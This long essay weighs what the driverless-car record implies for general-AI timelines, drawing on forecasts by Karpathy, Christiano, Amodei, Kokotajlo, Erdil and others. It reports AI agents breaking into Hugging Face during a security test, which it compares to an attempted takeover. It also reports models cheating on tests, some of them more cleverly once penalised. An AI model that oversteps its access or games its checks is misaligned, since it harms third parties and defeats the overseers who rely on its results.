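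METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought. The comparison also reflects more than review, since researchers still have to wait for experiments and computing power however fast they write code. Still, nearly doubling a leading AI company's pace would be a large effect for tools that employees used mainly as assistants. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily determine AI's share, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

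Review works less well for actions an agent takes before its final answer. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Someone who checked only the agents' final answers would have been too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI says its staff's work on safety and alignment was already growing, and grew faster after the company responded to the incident.

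Karpathy's comparison with driving therefore fits some software agents much better than others. An agent that proposes a change to a program and waits for approval can be wrong quite often and still be worth using. But an agent that can delete records, send money or enter other people's systems may do damage before anyone reviews its work. Its developers can limit what it has access to, but within those limits the agent itself has to be right almost every time.

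## What does the driverless-car record imply for the date of general AI?

Driverless cars took many years to get from a faultless demonstration to a public service, and general AI could face a similar delay before people trust it with dangerous work. The driverless-car record is much weaker evidence about when somebody will first build general AI. A forecaster who concludes from it that general AI will also be slow to arrive needs a further assumption, usually that a general AI must be able to drive or that every kind of work has its own long tail. Current forecasters disagree most about whether AI will soon take over the research that makes AI better, and driving is poor evidence on that question.

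### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the simplest argument in 2019. AI should be able to drive before it matches human abilities in general, because a general AI could drive a car but driving doesn't require general intelligence. If Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for driverless cars was right, general AI couldn't arrive before about 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought it would arrive much later than that, and in his talks at the time he used the year 2300.

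Someone whose definition of general AI includes driving can't consider it more likely to arrive by 2035 than a car that can drive anywhere. By the same logic, if they give general AI a 30% chance by 2033, they must give that car at least 30% too, perhaps because the general AI would finally drive it. Urmson was estimating how driverless cars would spread as companies like his developed them. His estimate is weak evidence about whether a general AI developed outside the industry might solve the problem, so Brooks needed a separate reason to rule that out.

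Brooks also concluded more from the bound than it supports. Eighteen people interviewed for a book by Martin Ford gave dates for human-level AI that averaged 2099, and Brooks called them "wildly optimistic" on average. But 2099 is 30 years after the latest date he took from Urmson, so his criticism depends on his own view that general AI is much harder than driving. The bound does count against the shortest forecasts of the time. Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and 37% of survey respondents at a 2018 conference expected it within five to ten years.

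### Moravec's paradox

Many definitions of general AI cover only mental work. A system could meet one of these without being able to drive, so general AI could arrive before driverless cars unless driving is easier than desk work.

Driving may not be easier for a computer than intellectual work. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to do well on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because they inherit the results of that long evolution. Karpathy gave Patel the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth. In his 2023 post about the lost bets, Christiano applied the paradox to driving,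 which he wrote could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder.

The record since then partly supports him. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems about two months before California barred Waymo from its freeways. Robots are further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. But Waymo opened its first public service, in part of Phoenix, long before any AI could do research mathematics, and no AI can yet drive everywhere a person can. Whether driving or research mathematics came first therefore depends on how much driving the definition requires.

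### Thousands of fields

Karpathy's argument applies even if general AI doesn't have to drive. He told Patel that self-driving is "just one of thousands of things that people do". If each of the others has its own march of nines, building general AI means completing many of them.

He didn't calculate his estimate of a decade from this. He also listed abilities that agents lacked in October 2025, such as remembering what a user had told them and operating a computer well. And he had seen people, himself included, try to build agents too early. At OpenAI he worked on software that was meant to learn to use web pages by trial and error with a keyboard and mouse, but it succeeded too rarely to learn anything. The project lacked a language model, which turned out to be necessary, and he suspects that today's agents still lack other necessary parts.

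Different teams can work on different fields at once, so thousands of fields wouldn't take thousands of times as long as one. But the last field could still take far longer than the typical one. Suppose there are 1,000 fields and the time each takes follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of ten years and about two thirds of fields taking between 5 and 20 years. These figures are invented, and the results are calculated from them.

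| Share of fields finished | Years |
|---|---|
| Half | 10 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 50 |
| All 1,000 | about 90 |

So the argument is weak if general AI only has to do most mental work, but strong if it has to work in every field. A better general model could shorten the time every field takes, but if it cut each time by the same factor, the last field would still take about nine times as long as the typical one.

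### Patel's objections

Karpathy wasn't convinced by Patel's point that large models already come with much of what driving teams had to build. But he also said that a special-purpose system may in a sense be harder to build, because it isn't a by-product of a more general system that a company is already training at scale. This supports Patel's point, because driving teams in the 2010s had no general model to start from. Their ten years may be an overestimate for fields where a general model already provides part of what is needed.

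Patel next objected that a car's model has to be small enough to react in a fraction of a second. A car also has to power its own computer. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's driving chip drew 36 watts, which would use about 0.65% of a full battery over ten hours of driving. A computer that drew 100 times as much power would use about 65%. A model in a data centre doesn't run on a battery, and someone who wants a contract reviewed can wait a minute. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected large-scale knowledge work to have its own speed requirements.

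On cost, he accepted that software should spread much faster than cars. He then asked what would be the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on robotaxis, and how the law and insurers would treat an AI worker. These questions are about deployment, though, and a general AI could exist for years before anyone answered them.

One of Patel's points strengthens Karpathy's case. People usually say that driving took so long because a human driver makes a serious mistake only every seven years or so, a standard that few other jobs share. But coding agents work much faster than people, so even rare mistakes would add up quickly. In an invented example, a programmer makes one serious mistake every seven years, or about 14,000 working hours. If an agent did 50 times as much work per hour and a company ran 1,000 copies, they would do those seven years of work in about 17 minutes. Running day and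 night, agents as careful as the programmer would make about 85 serious mistakes a day between them. Software that replaces people in large numbers may therefore need more nines than the people did.

### Has Karpathy changed his estimate?

In October 2025, Karpathy called his ten-year timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions (Fortune, 2025). He was therefore arguing against forecasts of one to two years.

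His opinion of coding agents changed almost at once. In December he went from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and in March he said he had hardly typed a line since, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes one case in which he asked in plain English for a dashboard to analyse video, and an agent finished it in half an hour. He said the same work would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

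The Decoder reported in January that he still wanted people to watch the agents "like a hawk". The agents had moved from simple syntax errors to the subtler mistakes of a hasty junior programmer. They built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* uses Karpathy's reversal to ask what anyone could have learned about AI so quickly. One possible answer is that steady gains in reliability can make a tool useful quite suddenly. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the programmer has to redo the failures. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the task takes 63 minutes on average with the agent, slightly longer than without it. At 80%, it takes 27. The programmer has gone from ignoring the agent to using it all day before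 its reliability has reached even one nine (90%).

Karpathy doesn't appear to have published a new date for general AI. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that most professionals were still seeing "only a modest uplift" while a small group felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". His ten-year forecast was for an agent that could replace an employee or an intern. Agents that need close supervision can't do that yet, so the forecast is still open. But his statement that agents "just don't work" stopped being true of his own programming within two months.

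### How much should one slow case count?

Christiano thought people were inferring too much from driverless cars. He wrote that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans, because most of it is easy and the driver's main job is to avoid failing in the rare moments that are hard. Most jobs are different, and in many of them the exceptional moments matter because they are chances to do something valuable. An investor or a scientist can be wrong most of the time and still do well from a few successes.

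After losing, he wrote that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from benchmarks, and he expected this to hold throughout machine learning. But he thought one missed date should change other forecasts only slightly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2016 someone gave equal weight to two views. The first is that AI products arrive about as fast as optimists expect, which gives driverless taxis a 50% chance of operating in ten cities by 2023. The second is that they usually take much longer, which lowers the chance to 15%. When 2023 passes without taxis in ten cities, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the slower view from 50% to 63%. The forecast for the next product of this kind falls from about 33% to 28%. The missed date would be much stronger evidence against the view of a forecaster who had given the taxis a 95% chance.

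In July 2023 Christiano gave transformative AI about a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. He meant systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He also pointed out that the people he knew who worked on driverless cars had thought his forecast for those cars too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low.

By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried. He now sees about a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, according to Patel's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His 2023 estimate works out to about 3.5% a year if spread evenly over ten years, and it was for an event that sounds no harder to reach. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation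 but says he speaks only for himself. His reason for the change is the progress of AI research, and driving seems to have very little to do with it.

### The estimate of under 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give the most sceptical detailed estimate, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimate the probability of each software, hardware and political step it would need, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiply the results. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

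The result is very sensitive to the individual probabilities. Ten steps at 58% each also multiply to about 0.4%, but ten steps at 80% give 11%. Few people could say with confidence whether 58% or 80% is the better estimate for a step such as scaling up chip production. The steps are also likely to succeed together, since AI good enough to complete the early ones would help with the later ones. The method accounts for this only if the forecaster raises the later probabilities enough.

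Driving is evidence on one of the steps, that AI must learn new tasks faster than people do. Ted Sanders argued in 2023 that a Go program can learn overnight because a computer can simulate the game exactly and score it for free. A driving program has neither advantage, and had learnt more slowly than a teenager despite billions of dollars of investment. He thought many other tasks, such as teaching swimming, would be like driving, and that few of them would attract that much money.

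A critic replied that Sanders was using the same evidence more than once. Poor algorithms or too little computing power could each explain the slow progress in driving alone, so that slow progress couldn't also count as separate evidence that AI learns slowly. The critic also objected that, on the paper's assumptions, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. If driving uses 1% of that, a car should need at least 10^18, but existing cars managed with about 10^14, or ten thousand times less. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but answered that the cars were still far worse than people in snow, in crowded car parks and in places they hadn't mapped.

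He also said in advance what would change his mind, which few people in this debate have done. If driverless taxis still struggle with rare situations in 2030, he will lower his estimate for general AI. If they are common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he won't change it, and if they spread quickly to every country, he will raise it a lot. By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Waymo's cars still had trouble with roadworks, but the company had added nine metropolitan areas in nine months. In 2023 Sanders hadn't expected its cars to cope well with even one new city.

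### Slow spread after the invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University instead use driving to argue that AI products are adopted slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates adoption from inventing AI methods and building products. Driverless taxis fit their argument well, as they still provide only a tiny share of ride-hailing trips.

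This argument is about the effects of general AI more than its date. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity breaks it, and named self-improving AI as a possible one. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". He said that no single milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, whatever companies achieve in the laboratory.

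He also noted that software engineers and AI researchers were having to adapt before the lawyers and journalists he had been advising. Driverless taxis are therefore not a reliable guide to every field. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers before it lets an AI treat patients, but an AI company needs nobody's permission to use its own model on its own research. Adoption can therefore be slow in most of the economy but fast in AI research, where it affects how soon better AI arrives.

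### Can one model shorten many tails?

Karpathy's thousands of fields are a serious obstacle if each needs its own repairs, but they matter much less if one improved model reduces failures in all of them at once.

There is good evidence that progress in AI carries over from one task to another. General-purpose models now match or beat human translations in many language pairs, and the same kind of model has improved quickly at reading difficult medical scans, solving mathematics problems and writing software. Driving companies had no such advantage in 2016, when better machine translation did not help a car drive.

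But the shared model isn't equally good at every task. Even within OpenAI, agents are much better at some technical jobs than at others, and METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between fields. If time horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than the leader's would take more than two years to reach the leader's current level, and one whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter would take more than three.

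In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about whether AI's skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other tasks. Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. His main doubt was about work that is hard to verify, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Patel took this doubt as a sign that the models weren't really general. Amodei replied that they already generalise a good deal, and that even in the bad case AI would do all the verifiable work. Thezvi mostly agreed with Amodei but added that results are usually worse outside the tasks used in training.

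Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A few experiments like these can show that the gap exists, but not how fast it is closing.

Karpathy suspects that the knowledge models absorb from the internet may even hold them back. He told Patel that agents are not very good at going beyond what is already on the internet, and that they might do better with less memorized knowledge and the same problem-solving ability. If he is right, a larger model trained on the same internet would help more with the common cases in each field than with the rare ones. The evidence from 2026 fits a version of this view. One model can quickly reach a useful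 level in thousands of fields, but nobody has shown that it can also reach the later nines of reliability.

### Does AI research need many nines?

AI research shares several features with the tasks that AI mastered early. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and the researcher can try again. An agent that produces a real improvement in only one attempt out of 50 could still be worth running, provided somebody can tell which attempts worked.

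So the reliability has to come from the test. Suppose, for illustration, that agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 are real improvements. A test that accepts 90% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones will accept 18 good and 49 bad, so nearly three quarters of the accepted changes are useless. A second, independent test with the same acceptance rates would leave about 16 good and two or three bad, which is 87% good. With enough independent tests, poor agents can produce reliable results, but a poor driverless car can't be made reliable this way.

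This could fail for two reasons. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and testing it on a large one can be very expensive. The tests may also not be independent. Companies train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat to get them, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Penalising the cheating sometimes produced models that cheated more cleverly. A change that wrongly passes the first test could then wrongly pass the second too.

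Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The two fields are alike in that both tolerate failed attempts. But software can check a formal proof exactly, while an experiment gives a noisy result. Even in mathematics, people can fall behind. Business Today reports Karpathy's remark that mathematicians might spend a while poring over the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October.

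A failed experiment does little harm, but other things an agent does while running it can do more. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and what they did affected another company. Christiano thinks the break-in unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. Research agents may not need to be very reliable to find a better training method, but they need to be much more reliable at staying within the limits their developers set.

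Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree about how much automated research would speed up AI progress. Patel, who put the question to them in November, calls it their main disagreement. If a company has a fixed number of chips and a fixed amount of data, better AI finds ways to get more out of both, which produces better AI, and so on. Erdil said that this loop, if strong enough, might give something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks that has a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, because the evidence isn't good enough to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

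Fitting ten years of progress into six months would require a twentyfold speed-up. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was 1.9 times, with people still directing most of the work. Nobody knows whether the feedback loop would get stronger or run out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, looked back after six months and found light evidence that such a takeoff would take much longer than in the scenario.

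Kokotajlo also expects AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up. If he is right, driving would benefit too, because a system that learnt from one or two examples, as a person does, would avoid much of the curse of rarity. On this view, driverless cars have been slow to arrive because of a limitation of current methods that better AI will remove. Erdil's doubts about the research loop are therefore a better reason to expect a slow finish than the driverless-car record is.

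### What current forecasts predict

The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* includes Patel's own forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The table lists it with the other forecasts, and the last column is a judgement about what each definition covers.

| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Date or chance | What the date covers |
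|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2019 | Human-level general AI, including driving | 2300 | Capability |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 | Capability, cost and production at scale |
| Christiano, July 2023 | The impact of cheap simulations of any expert | About 30% by July 2033 | Capability and cost |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's or intern's job | About 2035 | Capability and reliability |
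| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% by 2036 | Capability |
| Patel, 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Capability |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 1 in 3 within a year, with no slowdown | Capability |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Capability |
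| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Capability |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably deployment too |

Most of the early dates are for capability, so someone who reads Patel's 2030 as the year when AI doctors will work alone has to add time for proving them safe and getting hospitals to adopt them. For cars, the first faultless rides came six or seven years before the first public service. It is doubtful that the same gap should be added here, because part of that time went into basic engineering and expert-level AI could help with the remaining steps. The line between capability and reliability is also not always clear. A surgeon who operates brilliantly nine times out of ten isn't one of the best in the world, so "as good as the best experts" may already require several nines of reliability in some fields.

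One of Amodei's forecasts missed because of this kind of ambiguity. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said that this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. thezvi still counts it as clearly wrong. A forecast can come true in the place its author knows best long before it comes true in general, as with driverless cars in San Francisco.

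The forecasts haven't all moved in the same direction. Christiano's date is now much earlier, while Brooks had moved his back from 2200 to 2300 by 2019. Amodei says that AI is progressing at the pace he expected, give or take a year or two, with coding ahead of schedule. Other changes are harder to follow, because when FutureSearch compared how the *AI 2027* forecasters had revised their dates, it wasn't always clear which event they meant.

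Two forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will count only modestly against Kokotajlo, because he gives full automation of AI research that year only slightly better than even odds. Three or four years in a row without superintelligence would count against him much more.
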